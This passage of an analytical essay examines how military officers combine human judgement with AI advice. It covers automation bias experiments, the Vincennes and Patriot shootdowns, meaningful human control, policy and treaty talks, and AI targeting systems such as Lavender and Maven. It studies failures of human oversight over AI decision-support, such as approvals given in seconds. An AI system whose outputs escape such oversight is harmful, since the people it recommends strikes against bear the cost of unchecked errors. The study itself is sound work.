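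Since commanders cannot rely on an AI system's explanations, Hill and Blair propose comparing several independently developed systems. Artillery units already use a similar check, firing only when separately calculated solutions agree. The commander would receive the recommendations on which the systems agree, and people would scrutinize any disagreement.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this could help. Suppose that of 100 plans that experienced officers consider reckless, only 10 are sound. A second AI system approves 80% of the sound plans and 20% of the unsound ones. It therefore approves 8 sound and 18 unsound plans, so an approved plan has a 31% chance of being sound. If three systems with the same accuracy must all approve, and their errors are independent, the chance rises to 88%. If all three make exactly the same errors, it stays at 31%. The improvement therefore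 depends on how independent the errors are, and language models' errors seem to be far from independent. In a 2025 study, Elliot Kim and colleagues found that on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

Artillery calculations also have a right answer, whereas three sound plans for a campaign may have little in common. If each system drafts its own plan and the army adopts what they agree on, the result will tend to be conventional. A vote among Grant's subordinates might well have stopped the march on Vicksburg. It would be better for the other systems to look for flaws in an unconventional plan than to propose alternatives.

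Officers could do some of that work themselves by finding the claim on which the plan depends. Grant's plan required his army to feed itself from the countryside. His troops had already lived off local farms in December 1862, after Confederate cavalry burned his supply depot at Holly Springs. A doubtful officer could have checked that, but not whether the Confederate forces in Mississippi would unite against Grant before he reached Vicksburg.

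## Dividing the work: how people use machine advice

Officers can check only part of what a machine produces, so an army has to settle which parts of a decision to give the machine, which to leave to officers, and what to do when officer and machine disagree. Coordination means allocating these tasks and then combining the results into one decision. Engineers in China and the United States have proposed rules for allocating the tasks. Psychologists have mostly studied how people combine the results, and only a few of their experiments involve soldiers.

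### Facts for machines, values for people

Liu Wei directs a laboratory for human-machine interaction at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and writes about military uses of AI. He aims for what he calls hybrid intelligence, or human-machine fusion. *Integrated Human-Machine Intelligence* (Liu, 2023) starts from the philosopher David Hume's question of whether values can follow from facts. Liu argues that machines have facts but no usable values, and that they calculate while people do *suanji*, his term for intuitive thinking directed at a purpose. In everyday Chinese, *suanji* means scheming, and it reverses the two characters of the word for "calculate".

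*Understanding Human-Machine Intelligence* (Liu, 2022) briefly describes three stages at which human and machine contributions are combined. At the input, sensor data are added to what people perceive. In the middle, the machine's calculations are combined with a person's understanding of the situation. At the output, a person considers the machine's result in light of their values. In the clinic case, the drone would supply the image, and an officer might add that vaccines usually arrive on Tuesdays. The classifier would calculate 0.9, and the officer would ask whether that figure makes sense on a Tuesday. She would then weigh the answer against the harm of a mistaken strike.

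Liu also suggests that the order of work should depend on the information. When it is messy and varied, people should narrow the problem first, so that the machine can search a small area quickly and accurately. When the difficulty is volume, the machine should first sort the information into a few areas for people to study. He thinks expert involvement matters more as machines become faster and more precise, because an enemy can feed them false signs. But he leaves open when control should pass between person and machine, and whether they should work at the person's speed or the machine's.

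Liu's claim that machines lack values depends partly on how he defines values. DARPA's triage software stores a medic's priorities as numbers and acts on them, but Liu would presumably count that as calculation. The division of labour doesn't depend on his claim, because an army could reserve value judgements for people even if software could imitate them, just as a court reserves verdicts for a jury.

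### Who should lead

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Machine Fusion Intelligent Decision-Making*, propose that people should lead when a task is open-ended and uncertainty is high, that machines should lead when uncertainty is lower, and that the two should work as equals when their strengths complement each other. They base this framework on a review of research in military, medical and driving applications, and consider the field to be in its infancy. They list changing the allocation during a task as future work.

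Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them at the U.S. Army's research laboratory, use more criteria. They would fit the partnership between people and machines to the complexity of the task, the time available and the certainty of the information. They expect software to draft many plans very quickly, and they worry that officers will supervise its output without understanding it well enough to intervene.

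Both schemes require a measure of uncertainty, and if the machine supplies it, they can fail in the cases where they matter most. The U.S. Air Force's target-recognition program, for example, was overconfident, so a rule that gives machines the lead when uncertainty is low would have given it the lead on the images it was least able to recognize.

Uncertainty about facts is only part of what makes a decision hard. Officers who agree on a probability may still disagree about how bad a mistake would be. Goldfarb and Lindsay's table handles such cases better because it also covers whether the aims are clear.

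The American criteria can conflict, because they favour the machine when time is short and the person when information is poor, and in combat both are often true at once. The army researchers are probably right to include time, since a rule that ignored it would be useless in air defence, but they don't say which criterion should take priority.

### What a combination can gain

Suppose an officer identifies vehicles correctly 80% of the time and a classifier 90% of the time, and that their errors are independent. They will disagree in 26% of cases. The classifier will be right in 18% of all cases and the officer in 8%, so if she knows nothing more, she should always side with the classifier. The pair then scores 90%, the same as the classifier alone.

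She adds something only if she knows where the classifier is weak. Suppose it is right 95% of the time on familiar vehicles, which make up nine-tenths of the total, and 45% of the time on vehicles under an unfamiliar net. Its overall accuracy is still 90%. If she follows it on the familiar vehicles and uses her own judgement on the others, where she is still right 80% of the time, their combined accuracy is 93.5%.

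People often fail to achieve such gains. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. It tended to outperform both when people were better at the task than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A likely reason is that people who are better at the task are also better at judging when to accept advice.

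### When the advice shapes the judgement

A machine's advice may already include a judgement, even when the work is divided so that machines calculate and people judge. If the screen shows "strike" instead of a probability of 0.9, the software has compared that probability with a threshold, and every threshold reflects a judgement about how bad a mistake would be. A threshold of 0.85 treats a mistaken strike as about 5.7 times as bad as a successful one is good. An officer who accepts the recommendation also accepts that judgement, perhaps without knowing that anybody made it.

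A system that showed only a probability would leave the commander to judge which risks are acceptable, but advice also influences people through anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer they see. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1974, people watched a rigged wheel of fortune stop at either 10 or 65, then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25 after a 10 and 45 after a 65, although everyone could see that the number came from a wheel. People have much more reason to pay attention to a well-written plan from an expensive system, so it could anchor them too.

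Wilcox and Metcalf saw something similar on 18 July 2025 at the U.S. Army War College, where students on a course for staff officers played a game about the army's Pacific command. One team had Donovan, the language-model system from the Taiwan exercise. The organisers discouraged its use at first because of earlier experiments, but the team turned to it as soon as the organisers allowed it. Donovan produced a plan that looked sound but ignored limits on resources. Half an hour into play, the team realised that the plan would not work, but one member still defended it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team was so slow to correct the plan that it nearly lost the game.

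This was a single team, and Wilcox and Metcalf don't describe a comparison with teams that started from a flawed human plan. Staff officers also become attached to a general's first idea. The remark about the machine is more telling, because the player cited Donovan's approval as a reason after the team had found the flaw. Wilcox and Metcalf recommend that people think about a problem before they consult AI, and this team had at least some opportunity to do so. They don't report whether the team had written down its own plan, which might have given the players something to compare with Donovan's.

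Madison and colleagues describe two ways armies already test whether people understand a plan. In a confirmation briefing, subordinates restate the mission and the commander's intent. In a back brief, they explain in detail how they will carry it out, including the risks and the resources they need. An officer who had to give a back brief on Donovan's plan might have noticed early that resources were missing. Such a routine would also help show whether she had judged the plan or only passed it on, provided it was kept up under pressure.

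The slogan therefore still works as a rule about who has authority and what a screen should show. But it does not describe well how people use advice, unless they have decided how serious a mistake would be and formed some view of the facts before receiving it.

### Cadets and aircraft

Automation bias means following incorrect machine advice, or failing to act because the machine gave no alert. Algorithm aversion means rejecting correct advice because it comes from a machine. In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tried to measure both in future officers.

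In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's academy, took part in an online experiment in which they had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, using the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, each cadet judged ten aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, the cadet gave an answer, received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and then kept or changed the answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right, and whether its source had undergone extensive testing or was still in testing.

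The study compared the cadets with 702 members of the public who had done the same task in 2022. These people came from nine countries, had attended university and were 25 or younger.

Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias on the five easier aircraft, for which people could check all three features. The cadets changed their answer to match wrong AI advice in 3.9% of 516 trials, and the public did so in 9.0% of 1,592. But these totals include trials on which the AI was right, when nobody could have made this mistake.

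If the advice was wrong in about half of the trials, the cadets made 20 mistakes in roughly 258 opportunities, or 7.8%, and the public made 143 in roughly 796, or 18.0%. The researchers found similar rates, 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public, when they looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI. The two sets of figures describe the same behaviour, but the higher ones better show how often people go along with a machine that is wrong.

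Even these rates include some trials in which a person's first answer was already wrong and the wrong advice agreed with it. In the practice rounds, the cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%. If their first answers in the experiment were as accurate as in practice, the cadets gave up a right answer about 10% of the time when the AI contradicted it, and the public about 35%. But with only two possible answers, 52% is barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. Part of the public's "bias" may therefore have been a sensible response to being bad at the task. The gap between the groups remained after adjusting for practice scores, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly.

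The reported rates of algorithm aversion are much higher, at 44.4% for the cadets and 45.1% for the public. Kahn and colleagues conclude that people were more willing to discount correct advice than to accept wrong advice. This is doubtful because they recorded aversion whenever the AI was right and the person did not switch to its answer, which includes cadets who already had the right answer.

The cadets' 44.4% represents 229 trials, out of roughly 258 on which the AI was right. If cadets stuck to a wrong answer against right advice in all 229, they must have started with the wrong answer almost nine times in ten, on easy aircraft, after scoring 77% in practice, which is hardly believable. If their first answers were as accurate as in practice, only about 30 of the 229 would be such cases. So the 45% figures are not evidence of widespread distrust. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge the related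 problem that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, whatever they think of the AI.

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the source had undergone extensive testing, and it made little difference whether the source was human or AI. For the public, neither the testing nor the type of source made a clear difference. The paper gives two sets of overall switching rates, one about double the other, so the ratio is more reliable than the rates themselves. The cadets' response is encouraging because an army would want its officers to pay attention to a system's test record.

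It is less clear that West Point taught them this. The academy selects its students, and a higher share of the cadets were men and had studied science or engineering. ChatGPT also appeared between the two surveys and gave many people their first direct experience of AI errors. Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that training caused the difference. The experiment didn't test whether people fail to act when a machine gives no alert, and matching wing shapes on a screen is very different from choosing a plan.

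### What serving officers say

Surveys of attitudes are consistent with the experiment. Cadets were more enthusiastic than the public about the benefits of AI, but on balance they disagreed that it is more accurate than people, while the public on balance agreed. Paul Lushenko surveyed American officers using a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of an imaginary system at once to find which affect people's trust. According to Kahn and colleagues, his research found that officers and cadets trusted AI in theory but had a "conservative understanding of the appropriate use and oversight of AI".

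That attitude is reassuring, but few officers would tell a researcher that they plan to approve whatever the system recommends. Surveys are better at showing which systems officers would accept than at predicting what they will do when they are tired and short of time. Speed matters here because American commanders have reportedly used AI in the war against Iran to cut targeting steps from hours to minutes.

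### The *Vincennes*: accurate data and a wrong picture

The official record doesn't support the claim that the AEGIS combat system on the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian before the ship shot it down in 1988. Kahn and colleagues make this claim and write that the crew rejected the identification. Writers often use the case as an example of people rejecting a machine that was right.

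The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) includes a review by Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Crowe wrote that AEGIS had collected accurate data, but that nobody had ever claimed it could identify an aircraft's type. People had to do that, and the captain had less than five minutes after he learned of the possible threat.

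The crew first misidentified the airliner after a machine reading. Aircraft carry transponders that answer a radio challenge with a code. A crew member picked up a military code and announced an Iranian F-14 fighter, though the airliner was sending only a different type of code. The equipment searched at a set distance until someone changed it by hand, and it may have picked up another aircraft near the airfield the airliner had just left. One officer suggested that the contact might be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the operations room questioned the F-14 report.

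The crew's belief that the climbing airliner was descending is a better example of people overriding good data. The captain received correct altitudes until the aircraft was about 15 miles away, when a crew member began to report a descent. Three others shared the belief, possibly because they had heard it from him. The captain decided to fire only 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent, and the aircraft had passed 13,000 feet when he fired. The *Los Angeles Times* reported in *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* that the crew had also misread the speed and bearing data.

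The crew expected an attack and believed they saw one. They failed to use accurate altitude data, but nothing in Crowe's review suggests that anyone ignored it because it came from a computer, so "algorithm aversion" is a poor description of the error.

Crowe doubted that the altitude report had been decisive, since the aircraft could have attacked from where it was and had not answered warnings. He was not a neutral judge, because he had earlier told the public that the plane was diving, as the *Los Angeles Times* pointed out in *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. But he made a good practical suggestion, that the navy consider showing "ascending" or "descending" on the ship's large display so that nobody would have to work it out from changing numbers under fire.

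### The Patriot shootdowns: trust in the wrong output

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a U.S. Navy F-18. The batteries had misidentified both aircraft, and three aircrew died, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. A Patriot radar also mistakenly tracked another American fighter, whose pilot responded by attacking the radar.

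The Patriots had also apparently shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, and the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, called the system a substantial success. Yet a review by the U.S. Army Research Laboratory found that 18% of engagements hit friendly aircraft, which matches two engagements in eleven.

The board blamed poor identification equipment, weak links between the batteries and the rest of the air defences, and the way crews operated the system. Patriot worked largely automatically, and the army had trained its operators to trust the software. That made sense against a heavy missile attack, which would leave no time for discussion, but Iraq fired few missiles and many friendly aircraft were flying. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the army admitted that 12 years of training aimed mainly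 at ballistic missiles had let some of the skills for tracking aircraft decline.

The operators also had little evidence to contradict the software. MIT Technology Review described how the control station displayed the computers' conclusions as icons on a screen. A missile icon looks the same whether the classification is solid or doubtful. The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the aircraft had not answered the battery's friend-or-foe signal, and that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

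The shootdowns are a much clearer case of automation bias than the *Vincennes* is of aversion, but individual operators were not the main source of the bias, because they did what the army had taught them. Kahn and colleagues argue more generally that if an organisation instructs its people to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with whoever wrote the instructions. The Washington think tank CNAS (2017) treats the shootdowns as a warning about human-machine collaboration in the more autonomous systems to come.

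A general order to trust the system more might have helped with the altitude readings on the *Vincennes*, but it would have made the Patriot batteries more dangerous. Operators need to know which outputs are reliable and in what conditions. AEGIS measured altitude well but did not identify aircraft types, though another device on board seemed to. Patriot was good at destroying ballistic missiles, but that was little evidence of how well it could recognise a Tornado.

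### Remedies that researchers have tested

Researchers have tried several ways to improve how people use advice, with mixed results. Most of the experiments took place outside armed forces.

Training helps with some errors. In 2000, Linda Skitka and colleagues tested people on a simulated flying task with an automated aid. Specific training about automation bias made them less likely to follow the aid's wrong instructions, but no better at noticing problems it had missed. Two people working together did no better than one, so armies may not solve the problem by requiring a second person to sign off.

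Seeing a system fail may work better than being warned that it can. In 2008 Elin Bahner and colleagues had 24 people run a simulated industrial plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, though they were still at risk of following a wrong one. The result supports Wilcox and Metcalf's advice to have planners break the models in training before they rely on them. Users get little practice in catching failures when a system rarely fails, and a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people wrongly followed an aid more often when it was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

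**Deciding before seeing the advice** is the remedy best suited to anchoring. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested designs that forced people to think, including one that asked for their answer before showing the AI's. People accepted wrong advice less often with these designs than with ordinary explanations. However, they liked these designs least, and those who enjoy hard thinking benefited most.

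Committing to an answer first can also make people stubborn. In a 2022 study by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with the help of AI. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Answering first therefore suits cases where the person is good at the task and following wrong advice is a greater danger than rejecting right advice. The West Point experiment can't show whether it helps cadets, because all of them answered before seeing the advice. That design may partly explain why they rarely followed wrong advice, and they might do worse with a system that shows its answer at once.

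**Showing a machine's confidence in its advice** has helped pilots. In a 2006 experiment, John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter gave 30 pilots in a simulator an aid for dealing with ice on the wings. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half saw its confidence change from moment to moment. The second group stalled less often and was more willing to reverse a response that was not working.

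In a 2020 study by Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues, people who saw an AI's confidence were better at judging when to rely on it, but their decisions were no more accurate, apparently because they knew little that the AI did not. The confidence shown also has to match how often the system is right. A crew that saw 90% beside an answer from the air force's faulty target-recognition program would have been worse off than a crew that saw no number. It would be safer to show how often the system has been right on similar images, if the army has such a record.

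Explanations are a disappointing remedy for misplaced trust in AI. In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was correct. Kahn and colleagues cite a later review in which the most effective designs made people engage critically with the output and verify it independently. In that review, explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust, especially among people who knew little about AI.

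These results suggest a short routine for the commander with ten minutes. Before opening the classifier's report, she looks at the footage and writes down what she thinks the vehicle is and how bad a mistaken strike would be. Then she reads the score and the system's record on similar images. This takes perhaps two minutes. If the launcher may fire within one minute, she won't have time for the routine, and headquarters should already have decided how bad a mistaken strike would be. Nobody seems to have tested such a routine on commanders making real choices between plans.

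An army that tests for automation bias should count the mistakes that get through, as well as how often people defer to the machine. Suppose a classifier makes 50 errors in 1,000 identifications, and a wary officer catches 30 of them, so 20 get through. A better classifier makes only 10 errors, but the officer has learned to trust it and catches none. She now shows far more automation bias, yet half as many mistakes get through. If she had still caught 60% of the errors, only 4 would have got through. Her trust becomes much more dangerous if an enemy discovers which images cause those 10 errors and produces more of them.

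## Human control in policy and in recent wars

A commander can form her own view before reading a machine's advice only if her army gives her enough time and information. Most governments say people should keep control over the use of force, but they disagree about what this requires. Armies that have used AI heavily in war have published little about what their officers did before approving a strike.

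### More than a person in the loop

The British group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" to the debate on autonomous weapons in 2013. It means that people understand a weapon's use well enough, and have enough influence over it, to be answerable for its effects. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) contrasts this with an operator who pushes a button by reflex whenever a light comes on. He is in the loop, since the weapon cannot fire without him, but his only effect is a short delay.

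Control can also fail when an operator influences one part of the process while the choices that matter most happen elsewhere. It can fail, too, when an operator makes a real difference to the outcome but doesn't know what the system can do, or is too exhausted to respond properly. These failures matter in law because criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, and a government cannot create these by naming somebody as responsible.

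A veto has the same limits. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, notes that an operator on the loop may have only a short time to stop an attack. If the commander has 15 seconds to veto a strike beside the clinic but needs two minutes to find out whether anyone is inside, her veto does nothing to prevent that mistake. Bode argues that a person at the end of the process provides only the appearance of control. She adds that focusing on this last step diverts attention from earlier ones, such as preparing the data.

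Experts also disagree about when people must exercise control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite one view that careful planning under NATO's targeting procedures is enough, and another that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it begins. A staff that plans for a week and then releases a drone over a district could satisfy the first view but not the second.

### Tracking and tracing

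Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, adapted from a philosophical theory of moral responsibility. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. The second, tracing, requires that the system's actions can always be traced to at least one person who helped design or use it and who properly understood both what it does and the moral significance of that.

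Engineers usually think of control as a causal link, such as a hand on a joystick. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains that tracking instead concerns how far a system's behaviour changes when its controllers' reasons change. One way to test this in the clinic case is to keep the vehicle and its score of 0.9 fixed while changing one other fact at a time, such as moving the vehicle to an empty desert or filling the clinic with families. A drone that attacks anything scoring above 0.85 would fire every time, so it fails the tracking condition even when it destroys a real launcher and hurts nobody else.

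Developers could give the drone a map of medical buildings, and it would respond to the clinic as long as the map was accurate. If a commander makes the decision, the system to examine includes her, the software and the procedures that connect them. Together they can respond to the families in the clinic if somebody sees the families and tells her in time to call off the strike.

The tracking condition does not specify whose reasons count. An officer who sets *k* at 50 and one who sets it at 200 would want the drone to behave differently on the same evidence, and it cannot follow both. *Many roads lead to Rome*, an interview study of doctors' attitudes to decision-support software, notes that anyone who applies the condition must first establish which moral reasons are relevant and whose they are. An army can settle this by order, but somebody has to judge what the order should be.

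To illustrate tracing, suppose the developers know that a score of 0.9 may mean a probability of only 0.32 in a district where launchers are rare. The commander knows about the clinic but reads the 0.9 as a 90% probability, so nobody understands the whole strike. If the army teaches her what the score means in this district, she can consider both facts together.

A weapon can meet one condition and fail the other. If a commander releases a drone knowing that it takes no account of clinics, her army can trace the result to her, but the drone doesn't track the reasons for sparing a clinic. A network that reliably avoids clinics does track those reasons, but if nobody involved understands when it will avoid them, the army can't trace the result to anyone. Both conditions also seem to be matters of degree, so an army that adopted them would still have to decide how much tracking and how much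 understanding are enough.

### What governments require

The main US policy, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive, reissued in January 2023, does not use the phrase "meaningful human control". It requires rigorous testing, but it does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop. The US government explained in a 2018 white paper, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, that "appropriate" is a flexible term because no fixed level suits every case.

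Some flexibility is sensible, because a ship's crew may have seconds to stop an incoming missile, while a staff planning to destroy a bridge may have days. But the directive sets no minimum for the time or information a person must have, so it is hard to say what would violate the clause.

The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons. A program that only proposes targets therefore seems to fall outside it, even if officers accept nearly everything it proposes.

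The update that President Trump ordered in June 2026 was due by 3 September. According to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, one aim was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In a letter to the defence secretary, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if a revision shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement. On 16 September, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) still cited the 2023 version.

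Congress may put the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee included it in its draft of the annual defence bill, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The draft would also apply the phrase to planning attacks, which could close the gap for software that only makes recommendations. However, NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the text does not explain what such judgement would look like.

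The American targeting doctrine of April 2026 has a similar omission. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on decisions made with AI but does not supply them. NDTV reports that the doctrine expects the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems".

American allies use similar language. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, compares the American wording with the British and NATO versions. Since 2022, British policy has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The British phrase gives a commander no more guidance than the American one, because someone still has to decide what is appropriate.

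In a working paper for the UN talks in July 2022, China proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulating acceptable ones. It listed five features of an unacceptable weapon: it is lethal, it works without human control throughout its task, nobody can stop it once it has started, it kills indiscriminately, and it learns in use until its abilities exceed what people expected.

If a weapon must have all five features, as the wording suggests, the ban would cover almost nothing that armies want to build. It would not apply to the drone above the clinic if its developers had frozen the classifier's weights, or if its crew could call it back. China wants acceptable weapons to remain under human control at all times, but the paper does not define how much a person must know or do. In November 2024, the Chinese and American presidents agreed that people should control any decision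 to use nuclear weapons.

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the United States launched in 2023, covers decision-support systems as well as weapons. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024, but China and Russia had not. One provision, which Kahn and colleagues quote, urges states to train the people who use or approve military AI so that they understand its limits and are less prone to automation bias.

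This comes closer to the tracing condition than any of the other texts, because it concerns what the person approving a strike understands. But the declaration is not legally binding and does not specify how much training is enough. The final text of November 2023 also dropped an early version's commitment to human control over decisions on nuclear weapons.

### The talks in Geneva

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026 a group of government experts agreed by consensus on elements for a new instrument, according to Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026). They did not decide whether it should be a treaty or something weaker. In Human Rights Watch's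 *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaigning organisations asked the convention's members to negotiate a binding protocol within a year.

The members held their five-yearly Review Conference from 16 to 20 November. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). All 128 members have to agree, so a single objection can block a decision. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) cites a *Guardian* report that Russia obstructed stricter limits by drawing out the talks.

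Early on 21 November the conference settled on a compromise. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the expert group has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, stressed that a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and noted that in October 163 states had supported a General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations.

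The members have therefore not settled the rules' legal force or much of their content. The Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Under this proposal, a drone programmed to attack rocket launchers would probably be restricted rather than banned, unless it counted as unpredictable. Negotiators would have to define "unpredictable", which would be difficult because, as Holland Michel points out, even a well-understood drone makes unpredictable moves in an unfamiliar place.

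*Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) explains that a person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. By contrast, the most controversial software in recent wars only supports decisions, so even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons might not apply to it.

### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

Israel's army has used two such systems in Gaza. The Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets, while Lavender scores people on how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that the army used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that a machine had produced 100 in a day, half of which the army attacked.

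In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an account of Lavender in *+972 Magazine* and the Hebrew site Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They told him that early in the war Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said an officer often spent about 20 seconds on each case before the army bombed the target, mainly to check that the target was a man. One officer said he added nothing beyond a stamp of approval.

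The officers also said that the army knew Lavender was wrong about 10% of the time. According to Abraham, this figure came from a manual check of several hundred names, after which the army allowed officers to rely on the list. If the same rate applied to all 37,000 people on the list, about 3,700 did not belong there. Nobody has published how many of those people the army attacked. The rate also doesn't count the target's family and neighbours, who could die even when the identification was right. Abraham's reports gave no comparable error rate for the Gospel.

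The army denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It called Lavender a database for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of people soldiers could attack. It said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently and verify that an attack was lawful.

Later reporting also challenged the first accounts. Citing a 2024 article by Elizabeth Dwoskin of the *Washington Post*, Kahn and colleagues think the claim that reviews lasted only seconds was probably wrong. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that human commanders had chosen to accept. They say this in a footnote without examining the evidence, so it weakens the 20-second claim but does not refute it. Abraham relied on anonymous officers who may have seen only part of the process, and the army has not released records that would settle the question.

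The accounts agree more than they appear to, because Abraham's sources also described commanders lowering the score at which a person became a target. A longer review would not necessarily correct this, since an analyst could spend an hour on each name and still apply a threshold that allows too many mistakes.

### Maven in the war with Iran

The United States used its Maven Smart System in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Maven combines image recognition with other data to help staffs find and prepare targets. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude, Anthropic's language model, works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets.

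Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that on 11 March an American commander said AI tools could do in seconds work that had taken hours or days, and that people would always make the final decision to shoot. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* cites a more modest claim from Bloomberg, that Maven helped to cut much of the work on target lists from hours to minutes. The two claims may describe different tasks, such as searching data and checking a list.

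American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. doc.surf's *2026 Minab school attack* gives a total of 6,000 for the first two weeks and claims that Maven can produce 1,000 target packages an hour, but it is a copy of a wiki article and so a weak source.

On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held a hearing in Washington, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). According to Oliverio, witnesses warned that human approval might not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. They were concerned that the person might become little more than an approval button. This can happen even if no machine fires by itself, because a person can approve every strike without having time to examine any of them.

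### Minutes per decision

Published figures allow a rough estimate of that time. Kahn and colleagues report that before 2026 the army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven and 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. They also report that Maven made targeting 100 times faster. The 2003 cell had about 100 times as many people, so this figure may describe the saving in staff rather than an increase in speed.

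Suppose 20 people reviewed the first day's 1,000 targets. Each would have 50 targets, and in a 12-hour shift of 720 minutes:

minutes per decision = 720 ÷ (1,000 ÷ 20) = 14.4.

The answer changes greatly with the assumptions:

| Who reviews the 1,000 targets | Minutes per target |
|---|---|
| 20 people, 12 hours each | 14.4 |
| The same 20, with two people checking each target | 7.2 |
| One officer who approves every strike for 24 hours without a break | 1.4 |
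| 2,000 people, 12 hours each | 1,440 |

The last row is 24 hours of one person's work per target, which shows how much human attention an army gives up if it cuts a staff from 2,000 to 20 but keeps the same number of targets.

The number of reviewers is the least certain figure. The 20 people worked for a different headquarters before the war, and the Pentagon has not published how many people reviewed targets for the attack on Iran. The calculation also assumes that the reviewers did nothing else, took no breaks and rejected no targets. If they examined two targets for each one struck, they would have had only 7.2 minutes per target.

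Another assumption, that all the work happens on the day of the attack, makes the estimate too low, because staffs prepare many targets for an opening assault weeks or years ahead. The pace also seems to have slowed. If the figure of 6,000 in two weeks is right, the average was about 429 a day, which would give the same 20 people almost 34 minutes for each target.

Fourteen minutes is longer than the commander has in the clinic case, and far longer than the 20 seconds reported from Gaza. A reviewer with fourteen minutes might have time to compare an old satellite image with a recent one, if they knew the file was old and had the recent image at hand.

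### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, American missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), which investigates civilian deaths in war, counts at least 157 people killed, most of them children, though other counts differ. American military investigators preliminarily found that the United States had carried out the strike, according to The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026). But the Associated Press (2026) reported in July that, more than 120 days after the attack, the government had neither released its findings nor directly accepted blame.

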